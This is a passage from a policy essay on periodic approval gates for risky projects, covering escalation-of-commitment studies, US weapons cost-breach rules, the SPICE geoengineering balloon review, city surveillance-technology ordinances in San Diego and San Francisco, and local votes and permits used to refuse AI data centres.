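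Only one of the five possible decisions at a gate ends the project. In a company, a hold still constrains the team, because it has no budget until the managers release it. The owner of a working data centre would lose nothing from a hold that left the servers on, and might prefer endless requests for better paperwork to a vote.

Companies adjust the method to the risk. A minor product change may pass through three stages instead of five, with junior managers as gatekeepers. The most senior people decide on expensive steps such as development and launch. A town could similarly let its council renew a small project and call a public vote only for a large one.

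### Gates without teeth

Cooper complains that many gates have no "teeth", because managers hold the meetings but hardly ever stop a project. A survey by Cooper and Edgett covered 211 businesses with median sales of $1 billion. In about half of them, gate meetings served mainly as progress updates and did not produce decisions. Absent gatekeepers and cancelled meetings were also common in about half. Only 37% of businesses said their gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions.

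The survey also compared the best performers at developing new products with the worst. Among the best, 85% had written criteria for continuing or stopping a project, versus about a quarter of the worst. Just over half of the best thought their gate decisions were objective and based on facts, versus 15% of the worst.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The businesses rated their own performance, and the reported percentages are consistent with groups of only 20 best and 27 worst performers. Well-run companies may also be more likely to write criteria, so the criteria may not explain their performance. Cooper and Edgett also headed the institute that owns the Stage-Gate trademark, and recruited respondents partly from its mailing list. The survey is better evidence of how gates fail, because companies that had signed up for news about the method had little reason to exaggerate its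 failures.

In the survey article, a surgical equipment maker owned by Johnson & Johnson cut the documents for each gate from 90 pages to fewer than five and expected gatekeepers to have read them. Residents would probably welcome the same change. But whoever writes the summary decides what the voters learn, so it should be somebody other than the developer.

### Why people keep failing projects going

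In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with two divisions. Some of them chose which division should receive $10 million for research. The rest learned that an earlier executive had chosen. Staw then told half of each group that the chosen division had done well and half that it had done badly, and gave everyone another $20 million to divide. On average, students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million. Students in each of the other three combinations of choice and outcome gave it less than $10 million.

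Staw concluded that people put more into a failing choice to justify having made it. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which means continuing a failing project because of what has already gone into it. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues pooled several decades of studies in a meta-analysis and found that people persisted more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already invested money or time.

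The original experiment has not held up as well as the general idea. In the 1980s, 96 people given the role of the responsible students put only 46% of the new money into the failing choice, compared with about 65% in Staw's experiment. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two later attempts to replicate the experiment, one that failed in 2021 and one with mixed results in 2022. Responsibility for the first decision is therefore probably one of several influences on how much people put into a failing choice.

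Continuing with a disappointing project is also sometimes correct. Suppose a project will cost 100 in total, and the developer learns partway through that it will earn only 40. If the developer has spent 20, finishing would cost another 80 and earn 40, so it should stop. If it has spent 80, finishing would cost only 20 and earn 40, so it should continue, even though the project will lose 60 overall. The same forecast can therefore justify stopping at an early gate and continuing at a late one. Escalation is the mistake of continuing in the first case because the 20 has already been spent.

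The developer's past spending is irrelevant to residents because it does not reduce the harm still to come. They can therefore be right to stop a project even when the developer is right to want to finish it.

### Five remedies tested on executives

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five ways of getting senior executives to abandon a failing product. The two that worked best were committing executives at launch to a stopping rule that was already fixed and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop. The new person did slightly better, but neither remedy completely removed the bias toward continuing. Better information did not help much, and neither did having executives write their own stopping rule at launch.

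*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the executives kept the product going, depending on the condition. In a control group, 14 of 41 did so. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues then investigated why a new decision-maker helps. They gave 142 business students and mid-level managers a case about an improved truck valve that required $2.5 million of machinery. In the case, some participants decided whether to launch the valve and were then put in charge of it, with the prospect of promotion if it succeeded. Others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss who decided, and then moved to another project. Two years later, everyone learned that a production fault nobody could fix had reduced the valve's market share. Selling the machinery would now bring in more than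 continuing.

The analysis left out 12 people who had opposed the launch or expected it to fail. Of the other 130, 68 kept the valve on the market. Whether people had made the first decision themselves mattered little once the researchers accounted for what they believed about the valve's prospects. Early optimism mattered more, because people who began with high hopes interpreted the bad results too favourably.

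A new decision-maker may therefore help only if nobody has already persuaded them that the project is promising. This complicates the earlier suggestion of replacing half a citizens' panel at each renewal, because the remaining members, who remember the developer's promises, may also still share its hopes. As a precaution, the panel could assess the project's current results before reading the original forecasts. Early opponents could likewise give too little weight to good results, though the experiment tested only optimism.

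These exercises had a calculable right answer, whereas people in real projects argue about the forecasts. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* studied a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone other than whoever made the first one. The poor results for self-written rules are a warning about frontier labs, which write the capability thresholds that are supposed to make them pause.

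### When cancellation is the default

The US Congress has applied both a fixed rule and a presumption of stopping to expensive weapons. The Nunn-McCurdy provision of 1982 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapon's cost per unit exceeds set limits. A breach is "critical" if the unit cost has grown by at least 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original one. Since 2009, a programme with a critical breach must be cancelled unless the Defense Secretary certifies that it should continue.

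The certificate must state that the weapon is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. It must also say that the weapon matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control further costs. Even with this certificate, the Pentagon must investigate the causes, restructure the programme and withdraw its most recent approval to proceed.

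In a 2011 report, the Government Accountability Office counted 74 significant or critical breaches by 47 programmes since 1997. Cancellations have been much rarer. After critical breaches, the Pentagon cancelled a Navy missile-defence programme in 2001, an Army scout helicopter in 2008, a presidential helicopter in 2009 and a radio for Army vehicles in 2011. Only the radio's cancellation clearly came after Congress had made cancellation the default, so these four cases are not evidence that the change made cancellation more common.

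The Pentagon has certified much larger programmes, including the F-35 fighter in 2010. In July 2024 it certified the Sentinel nuclear missile, although the estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion. The Defense Secretary runs the department that wants the weapon, and the judgement that it is "essential to national security" is hard for outsiders to disprove. A breach also tends to appear late, when much of the money has been spent and nobody has developed an alternative, so continuing may be the better choice by then. The presidential helicopter, by contrast, had lost the president's support. Barack Obama had said in February 2009 that the existing helicopter seemed perfectly adequate.

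The presumption is still useful when the certifier wants the programme to continue. An official must sign a specific claim, a separate Pentagon office must check the costs, and Congress can refuse the money if it is not convinced. With Sentinel, the Pentagon withdrew its approval for full-scale development and ordered a restructuring. In Cooper's terms, the law has mostly led to "recycle" decisions rather than "kill" decisions.

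The Nunn-McCurdy Act, which sets thresholds for cost growth in US weapons programs, shows how a numerical limit can go wrong. Until Congress changed the law in the mid-2000s, it measured growth only against the current baseline, which the Pentagon could revise upwards. After several revisions, a project could far exceed its original estimate without breaching the limit. A community should therefore compare a project with the developer's first promise as well as its latest one.

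Averages can also mislead. In 2010 the Zumwalt destroyer had a critical breach mainly because the Navy had cut its order from ten ships to three. Suppose designing the ships costs $10 billion in total and building each one costs $3 billion. Ten ships cost $4 billion each on average, and three cost $6.3 billion each. The average rises by 58% even though each ship costs the same to build.

An AI developer could benefit from the opposite effect. If a system's users double from 10 million to 20 million while harmful incidents rise from 100 to 180, the rate falls from 10 to 9 per million users. Judged by the rate alone, the system would seem to have improved despite 80 more harmful incidents, so a gate also needs a limit on the total.

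### A gate for a climate-engineering test

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) had a stage-gate that, unusually, considered public concerns as well as technical ones. Three UK research councils funded the £1.6 million project to study whether particles sprayed high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also wanted to fly a balloon at 1 km and pump at most 150 litres of water through a hose. This would show them how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, as a step towards designing a system 20 km high.

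The research councils withheld funding for the balloon until the team passed a stage-gate review. The review panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists. *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023) lists the panel's five criteria and its verdict on each.

| What the team had to show | Verdict |
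|---|---|
| The test is safe and its main risks are under control | Passed |
| The test complies with regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending further work |
| The team has described possible future uses and effects, and will review them as information emerges | Passed, pending further work |
| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses | Passed, pending further work |

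The project had already passed an ordinary ethics review, and the risk to anyone nearby was negligible. The unfinished work was to explain the balloon test to outsiders, including people living near the site, and to consider what the test might lead to. US ethics boards are not supposed to consider such long-range effects, so a similar committee there would have had less reason to delay the test.

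The panel met in June 2011. The team announced the test in September, and the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, postponed it the same month. Currie's *Geoengineering Tensions* says the funder thought there had been too little communication with the public and too little discussion of the impacts. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, and the rest of SPICE continued.

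### Why the balloon never flew

The gate, a patent dispute and a public campaign all contributed to the decision not to launch the balloon. The gate delayed the test from September 2011 because the funder had not released the money. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), the climate scientist Peter Cox said the uncleared gate was enough reason by itself to postpone. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, said the team had had enough of waiting. The results were meant to inform the rest of a project due to end in 2013, so each month of delay made them less useful. Matt Watson, who led SPICE, thought any further postponement would amount to cancellation.

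The patent dispute concerned the delivery equipment, which Hunt had applied to patent with a Cambridge colleague and the consultant Peter Davidson before anyone proposed SPICE, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*. The project team learned the details only a year after the work began, and many members, including Watson, were uncomfortable. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, and all the partners had agreed not to profit from the project's results, but some members feared that opponents would use the patent to allege a financial motive. None of the panel's five criteria covered patents.

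Opponents campaigned against the test at the same time, and more than 50 organisations signed an open letter demanding an end to the project. They argued that it would distract governments from cutting emissions and signal that Britain was preparing for an alternative. The panel had asked for more work in June, before the public announcement, so the campaign did not create those conditions, though it may have made the funder more cautious about releasing the money.

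*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) names the patent as the main reason for the cancellation. Watson listed the patent second, after the lack of international rules for such research, and said that many colleagues disagreed with his view that the test was premature. Most plausibly, the gate caused the postponement, and the delay and the patent then led the team to give up. The funder could still have withheld the money if there had been no patent, but the balloon might have flown before most of the team heard about the patent if there had been no gate.

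### Yes to the test, doubts about the technology

Pidgeon and colleagues had also given the panel evidence of public opinion. They recruited 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham for day-and-a-half workshops, without telling them beforehand that the subject was geoengineering. On the first day, participants learned about several ways to intervene in the climate and were mostly negative about spraying particles. On the second day, they heard about the balloon test and questioned a member of the SPICE team.

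Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with the technology itself. They asked what would happen next, who would be responsible, and whether countries could ever agree on how to control the climate. They also wanted work on international rules to be under way.

Someone can reasonably hold both views if there will be another chance to refuse. The SPICE panel could not promise one, because it ruled only on the balloon. People who expected each step to make the next one harder to stop had good reason to oppose the first. A reliable later gate would therefore also help developers, because approving a project early would be less risky.

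The workshops involved few people, all from one country, and by design they excluded campaigners and others with strong views. The SPICE team was supposed to consult those people separately. In seven other discussion groups, Macnaghten found deeper scepticism. Participants thought people would learn the technology's effects only by using it, which would make a small test a poor basis for the next decision.

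Scientists have proposed simpler gates based on physical risk, such as allowing any experiment below a certain size or requiring extra scrutiny only for outdoor experiments (Stilgoe, 2015, *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*). A size limit would have let the SPICE balloon through, since everyone agreed the test itself was harmless. Stilgoe argues that such limits ignore an experiment's purpose and the future it helps bring about. David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher, criticised the purpose of the SPICE test, saying the method was already cheap and the real problems were its environmental risks and who would control it.

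Stopping a harmless test also has a downside. Currie worries that cancelling a well-funded project will discourage scientists and funders from entering the field, leaving the world with a poorly understood technology that it may one day need. Currie does not count any projects abandoned for this reason, but the argument is persuasive, because a gate that prevents small tests also prevents people from learning what they need to know at the next gate. SPICE was an easy case, because the balloon was a small part of the project and nobody depended on it.

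### Rules for a gate that can stop a project

The stopping criteria that the community and the developer set at the start need checkable numbers, such as a monthly water limit measured at the utility's own meter. Any such list will miss something, as the SPICE panel's criteria missed the patent, so a gate could treat listed and unforeseen problems differently. Exceeding a written limit would end the approval unless residents voted to restore it. For an unforeseen problem, residents could only pause the project for a set period, perhaps 90 days, while an independent reviewer investigated. A short pause would also give anyone who wants to extract payment less leverage than an outright refusal.

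Deciders without a stake are harder to find, because affected residents have one by definition. In the weapons programmes, the danger came from a stake in continuing. A town council that has already spent a developer's taxes has such a stake, and so do the officials who negotiated the original deal. One solution is for an assessor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays to determine whether the project has exceeded a limit. Residents would then decide what to do about it, and the officials who made the deal would have no vote on the council or panel that handled the renewal.

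The project should also need something new from the gatekeepers at each stage. The research councils could stop the balloon by not paying for it. Frontier labs raise their own money, so a community has to control something else, such as building permits, connections to the power grid or a licence to use data. A town that permits one building of a planned five makes its next decision when the developer has spent roughly a fifth of the total. In the earlier example, bad news at that point still gives the developer a reason to stop. The real share will be higher if the developer has to buy all the land and build the power line first, so the town should examine the first permit most closely.

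Finally, the deciders should publish their reasons for continuing a project as well as for stopping one. If an official writes that no cheaper alternative exists, or that a leak will not happen again, the next reviewer can check whether that was true. Burkina Faso's research ministry gave no reason in its statement when it closed the mosquito project, which left the scientists with nothing specific to correct or dispute. When evidence involves trade secrets or security, the assessor can examine it privately and publish the finding without the underlying data.

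## Yearly approval of surveillance technology by cities

City councils that regulate surveillance technology have had to judge hundreds of projects, whereas the panel that held back the SPICE balloon judged only one. Under ordinances in Oakland, San Francisco, San Diego and several other US cities, a department needs the elected council's approval to use such technology and must report on it afterwards. The ordinances cover gunshot detectors, software that forecasts crime, and licence-plate readers, which use AI to build a searchable record of passing vehicles. They are among the few existing laws that require public bodies to go back to elected representatives about AI already in use.

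### San Diego's procedure

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which its Sustainability Department had proposed as a way to inform residents about traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realise that the 3,000 lights contained cameras, and in 2018 began using the footage to solve crimes, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by PANA, an immigrants' group that campaigned against the cameras. After protests, the mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020.

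TRUST SD, a coalition of 30 local organisations, then pressed for a general rule, and the council adopted one in August 2022 (Wray, *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, 2022). The table is based on the current text, from San Diego City Council's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 2, Article 10, Division 1* (2024).

| Step | What the ordinance requires | Can this step stop the tool? |
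|---|---|---|
| Community meetings | At least one in every council district where the department will use the tool | No, residents only comment |
| Impact report and use policy | The department describes the tool's risks, costs and alternatives, and proposes rules for using it | No, but the rules become legally enforceable once the council approves them |
| Privacy Advisory Board | Volunteers recommend approval, changes or rejection within 90 days | No, and staff can go to the council without a recommendation after 90 days |
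| City Council vote | The council must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights are safe, and that no effective alternative costs less and intrudes less | Yes |
| Annual report | The department reports by 1 February, and the board advises whether use should continue, change or cease | Only if the council votes to change or rescind the policy |

In practice, the yearly step includes a new vote as well as a report. *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's handbook, includes council approval of continued use in the yearly cycle, and the council voted on its plate readers in both 2025 and 2026. But the approval does not expire. A use policy stays in force until the council modifies it, so every approved tool would keep running if the council never took up the yearly item. The council therefore has the power of repeal that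 Jefferson distrusted, and a yearly occasion to use it.

The ordinance also requires a department to get fresh approval before using a tool for a purpose, in a manner or in a place that its policy does not describe. Anyone harmed by a material violation can sue for at least $1,000, but the city first has 30 days to correct the violation.

Before any of these steps, departments themselves judge whether a new tool counts as surveillance technology, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). This is the weakest point in the process. In 2026 the police signed a contract for Nova, a product of the plate-reader company Flock Safety, and the board learned of it from the press. The city attorney's office told the board that the agreement was only a trial and outside the board's remit. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had the same problem with the Reddit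 experiment, because only the researchers knew that their plan had changed.

### More than 300 tools in one year

The 2022 ordinance gave departments one year to put every tool they already used through this procedure. Shortly before the council's final vote, the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022) counted about 400 tools that might need review, more than half of them in the police department. Departments had compiled the list themselves and included Zoom and internet search engines.

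According to *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* (Wray, 2023), the city had identified more than 300 tools by July 2023, and none had completed the process. An adviser to the mayor told the council that 300 tools in nine districts meant about 2,700 community meetings, or more than ten every working day for a year. That was a worst case, since the ordinance requires meetings only in districts where a department uses the tool. Several council members wanted to cover many tools at each meeting, partly because some earlier meetings had drawn few residents.

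The council voted unanimously to move the deadline from September 2023 to September 2026. According to Governing, Seth Hall, a member of the coalition that helped write the ordinance, objected that even the first year had already been "borrowing against the protections of San Diegans".

Even with the extension, the minimum pace of review is too slow. The ordinance requires departments to submit at least one existing tool a month, and at that rate 300 tools would take 25 years. Yearly renewal makes the backlog worse because every approved tool must be reviewed again. A board that could review only 12 tools a year would spend every later year on the same 12 and never get to the rest.

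In early 2024 the council reduced its workload by exempting some technology from review. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that privacy advocates opposed the change. Some exemptions, such as the one for parking-ticket devices, probably do residents little harm. The exemption that matters most for AI covers software the police use to analyse data from tools that are already approved or exempt. For example, a council might approve ordinary cameras, and the police might later add software that searches the footage for anyone in a red coat. The police would still need approval for a new purpose, but they would be the first to judge whether it was new.

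The board has also saved time by grouping tools. In April 2026 it had 54 police technologies to consider, so it separated out the plate readers and accepted the other 53 in a single vote, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided any board member can pull a tool out of the group.

At the same meeting, a city official expected the board to finish reviewing about 24 tools from other departments by September, the extended deadline. By July, the official expected the reviews only to start by September (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Meeting*, 2026). The two groups total 78 tools, so exemptions and the removal of duplicates probably shrank the original list more than reviews did.

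### Objections from police and city staff

San Diego's budget analyst thought that the police and the city attorney's office might each need one or two more staff to prepare the reports, at $100,000 to $150,000 a person. At the top of that range, the cost would be $600,000 a year. The police department's 2023 proposal for new cameras and plate readers would have cost about $4 million. The analyst warned that the estimate was preliminary and that losing a tool could cost more than reviewing it. For example, if the council refused a building's security cameras, the city might have to hire guards.

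Delay is a more serious objection because some of these tools help solve crimes. San Diego police said they used streetlight footage in hundreds of investigations between 2018 and 2020, including homicides. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy. The cameras were useful, but these examples do not show how many of the cases police could have solved without them.

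Police also object to disclosure. San Diego's police chief said that federal agencies bar local officers on joint task forces from revealing what technology they use, and the council exempted those officers. In San Francisco, the district attorney and sheriff argued that publishing their methods would help criminals avoid detection. San Francisco's auditors answered that a city could keep sensitive details confidential and still require a policy and regular reports. That seems better than an exemption, which removes the review as well as the public disclosure.

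### San Francisco's unfinished list

San Francisco passed its ordinance in 2019 and asked departments to propose policies for their existing tools by the end of that year. Its Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, adopted the first policy in July 2021. By August 2024 the city had 53 policies, but 31 tools in use when the law passed still had no approved policy, according to the Controller's Office audit *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (October 2025). The police owned 22 of those tools, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

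The law lets departments keep using these tools until the supervisors decide. City staff blamed the missing policies on the pandemic and understaffing, since one full-time employee administered the whole ordinance. Secure Justice, a campaign group, complained in June 2023 and began legal action a year later.

The auditors also criticised the law for treating every tool it covered alike. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park went through the same process as a drone capable of facial recognition. US ethics boards have moved away from such uniform review for low-risk studies, and nearby San Jose also sorts surveillance tools by risk. Its privacy office can approve low-risk uses itself, publishes a plan for comment on moderate-risk uses, and sends only high-risk uses to the city council. The office had four full-time employees and one part-time employee for this work. San Francisco's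 supervisors rejected the auditors' advice to amend the law, replying that city staff already took a risk-based approach in practice.

San Jose's reports also give a council more information on which to base its decision. In 2023 the city's gunshot detector produced 270 alerts, of which the city confirmed 172 as gunfire and 51 as false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell from 33% of alerts before 8 July to 6% afterwards. A council could use those figures to judge whether the system was improving, but not how many shots it had missed. San Francisco's equivalent report gave only the number of alerts. San Francisco's fire department wrote only "The technology has been used according to policy" about drones.

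San Francisco has since loosened its rules. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which exempts public cameras from the ordinance and lets police try a new technology for a year before proposing a policy, then keep using it until the supervisors decide. That December the supervisors replaced yearly reports on each tool with one combined report per department every two years. Each department submits a resolution to accept its report, which is a weaker check than San Diego's vote on whether use should continue.

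### How San Diego's plate readers lost their approval

In June 2023, San Diego's advisory board recommended rejecting the plate readers because the police had left out critical information, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). But the council approved them by 6 votes to 3, and the city put up 500 cameras. At the first yearly review, in late 2025, the board recommended approval if the police improved their report, and the council kept the readers. In April 2026 the board unanimously opposed continued use until the police had carried out its recommendations, but because the board can only advise, the cameras stayed on.

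Opposition grew during 2026, partly because people feared the data would help federal immigration agents. In October, one council member who had supported the license plate readers changed sides, and a committee voted to end their use. The committee acted outside the yearly review. Its proposal still needed the full council's approval and could face the mayor's veto (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*).

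Then the public learned that police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department said its rules allowed this. Two more council members withdrew their support, and the council president moved the yearly review from December to 16 November. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously to withdraw authorisation for the readers, and by 5 to 2 to withdraw it for the streetlight cameras. The council renewed authorisation for dozens of other police tools. By noon the next day, all officers had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. The city kept footage that police had already saved as evidence and arranged for Flock to delete the rest.

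Public pressure was probably the main reason the council ended the two programmes. The same yearly review had renewed the readers in 2025, when the council had the same powers, and the city's earlier streetlight cameras were switched off in 2020, before any ordinance existed. The ordinance did give opponents a date to organise around and a board that had put its objections on record. It also let the council end those two programmes without changing the others. Non-citizens, who had particular reason to fear immigration enforcement, could speak at these meetings but could not vote for the council members who decided.

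Elsewhere, ordinary council powers have had the same effect. In November 2026, the council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, voted 8 to 3 to override the mayor's veto and ban the city from using Flock's license plate readers. Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) reports that the contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August. A supplier contract's end date can therefore work as a simple lapse rule if the council controls renewal.

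In October 2026, the Los Angeles City Council voted 9 to 6 against a police trial of license plate readers, but the trial went ahead because the council needed ten votes to send the agreement back to the police commission (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

### Who benefits when nobody decides

San Francisco and San Diego use several lapse rules, and each gives the department a different reason to hurry or to wait.

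| Tools covered | If the council does not decide | Effect of delay on the department |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: tools older than the 2019 law | Use continues | None |
| San Francisco: new police tools since 2024 | Use continues, though police must propose a policy after a year | None |
| San Diego: tools older than the 2022 law | Use may continue without review until a fixed date, now 9 September 2026 | None until the date approaches |
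| San Diego: older tools that have reached the council | Use stops after four council meetings without approval | The department loses the tool |
| San Diego: approved tools at yearly review | Use continues | None |

A rule that allows use to continue until a decision is made favours the operator. A San Francisco department that submits its policy years late faces no consequences in the meantime unless somebody sues. San Diego's four-meeting rule is much stricter, but the count starts only when the council first considers a tool, so it never starts for a tool that doesn't reach the council. The ordinance also does not specify what happens to a tool still awaiting review when the grace period ends.

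A "stop unless renewed" rule gives the operator a reason to seek a decision, but it fails in a different way when reviewers are overloaded. If San Diego had kept its 2023 deadline, the city would probably have had to pause hundreds of tools, some of which staff used every day. No council member voted for that, and because the extension covered the whole list, it protected intrusive tools along with harmless ones.

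A city can avoid this by applying the strict rule to no more tools than its reviewers can handle. Suppose a board can properly examine 24 tools a year and 20 of the city's 300 are high-risk. Approval for those 20 could expire each year unless the council renewed it, and the board could still spot-check four of the others. Triggers could prompt reviews of the remaining tools, as with low-risk research, provided that residents could challenge the risk ratings.

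Each extension should cover one named tool, for a stated reason and a short period. The rule can also depend on who caused the delay. The tool should stop if the department files late, but if the reviewers are late, it could continue for perhaps 90 days, during which the department could not add cameras, features or data-sharing. The department would then still want a decision, and the council would not have to choose between switching off a useful service and waiving the deadline.

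## What host communities can refuse: data centres

San Diego's council could end the use of plate readers because the city's own police ran them. No council runs a frontier lab's models, but the lab needs data centres to train them. A data centre needs land, electricity, water and often an air pollution permit. Local and state bodies control most of these, so a community usually has more legal power over a lab's data centres than over anything else the lab does.

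### The permissions a data centre needs

The table shows who normally makes each decision in the United States, though details vary by state.

| Permission | Who decides | Once or renewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board, sometimes voters | Usually once, and the permission stays with the land |
| Electricity | The utility, under state or federal oversight | Once, in a contract that often lasts a decade or more |
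| Water | The local utility for supply, an environmental agency for discharges into rivers | Supply contracts vary. Discharge permits last up to five years |
| Air pollution from on-site generators | A state or county agency | Once to build. Large polluters also need an operating permit, which lasts up to five years |
| Tax relief | The council, county or state | Usually once, often for ten years or more |

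Zoning gives residents the most influence, because elected officials can refuse to rezone land for many reasons. But US courts generally protect an owner who has built lawfully, so an existing data centre can keep operating after a later ban.

A data centre's environmental permits come up for renewal, but an agency decides by legal standards, as with a nuclear reactor's licence, and residents can only comment or go to court. Under the federal rules for air permits, an operator that applies on time can keep running under its old operating permit until the agency decides, so it has little reason to mind a delay.

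Ohio reviews some property tax relief more often. Each year a local review council checks whether companies have kept the promises they made in return for it. The city or county must then vote on the council's recommendations, which can include cancelling an agreement. But because the review is about broken promises, a company that had kept its promises could expect to pass even if residents had turned against it.

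### How many projects communities have stopped

In the most widely cited count, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. Data Center Watch is a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. The figure for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

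These totals combine cancelled projects with ones that may only be delayed, and adding the quarters together could count the same project twice. Another tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that community opposition ended 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Neither tracker shows how many of the developers then built elsewhere.

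Residents have also voted out officials who backed data centres. Four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats over a $6 billion data centre, and two in Independence lost theirs after supporting a tax break for another, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). Elections recur, but replacing the officials who approved a project does not cancel the approval.

### Votes in Port Washington, Monterey Park and Harwood

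In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee, voted by about two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind. Voters must now approve any new tax incentive for a large project, but the measure does not block the $15 billion campus that OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage are planning in the city (Particle.news, *Port Washington Voters Approve First Local Curb on Data Centers*).

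The residents got the right to vote after the biggest decision had already been made. Their vote could still matter if the campus's owners later want financial help with an expansion. It is also a mild form of refusal, because a developer that loses the vote can still build at its own expense.

Voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved a complete ban on data centres in June 2026, with 86% in favour in early results. The council had already banned them, and the developer of the one disputed project had withdrawn. Because of the public vote, only another ballot measure can now overturn the ban, according to Governing. That protects residents from a council that changes its mind under pressure, but like the Navajo moratorium, the ban has no date for reconsideration.

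On 3 November 2026 voters favoured restricting or opposing data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to a tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, which Greenwood (2026) breaks down in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Five of the successful measures were full bans, twelve were partial bans, two in Illinois only expressed opposition, and three in Maine were six-month moratoriums, which force a new decision when they end. Others require a public vote on projects above a certain size, including one in Wisconsin that covers any development costing more than $450 million, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the results in writing that the successful measures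 all banned construction or halted planned facilities.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where Applied Digital already had approval for a multibillion-dollar data centre. Residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent technical reviews, a public hearing and written findings for future large projects. A supporter of the proposal said the speed of the first project had "blindsided" residents. The mayor objected that the new rules would also burden other businesses and cost too much for a small city. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether residents support the data centre, but it shows that they may reject a review process they consider too expensive.

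Getting a question onto the ballot can be hard too. In Marana, Arizona, opponents of a 600-acre data centre campus collected about 2,800 signatures for a referendum, but the town clerk ruled them invalid because of a defect in the petitions, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). A renewal vote on a fixed date would not depend on volunteers filing valid petitions.

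### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, began operating its Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis in June 2024. To power it, the company installed 35 gas turbines without permits or input from neighbours, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The county health department considered the turbines temporary and so exempt from permits for up to 364 days. City council members learned of the project from the press, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of documents on the dispute.

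In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local environmental group appealed to the county's air pollution board, whose members the city and county mayors appoint. The board voted 6–1 for xAI in December, after a seven-hour hearing. Tri-State Defender reports that the board counted the removal of the temporary turbines in xAI's favour. By then xAI had used the site for more than a year. The board never ruled on whether the temporary turbines had been legal.

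*xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that xAI's Memphis permit expires on 2 January 2027. Another decision should follow, but health officials will make it under air-quality rules, without a vote by the neighbours.

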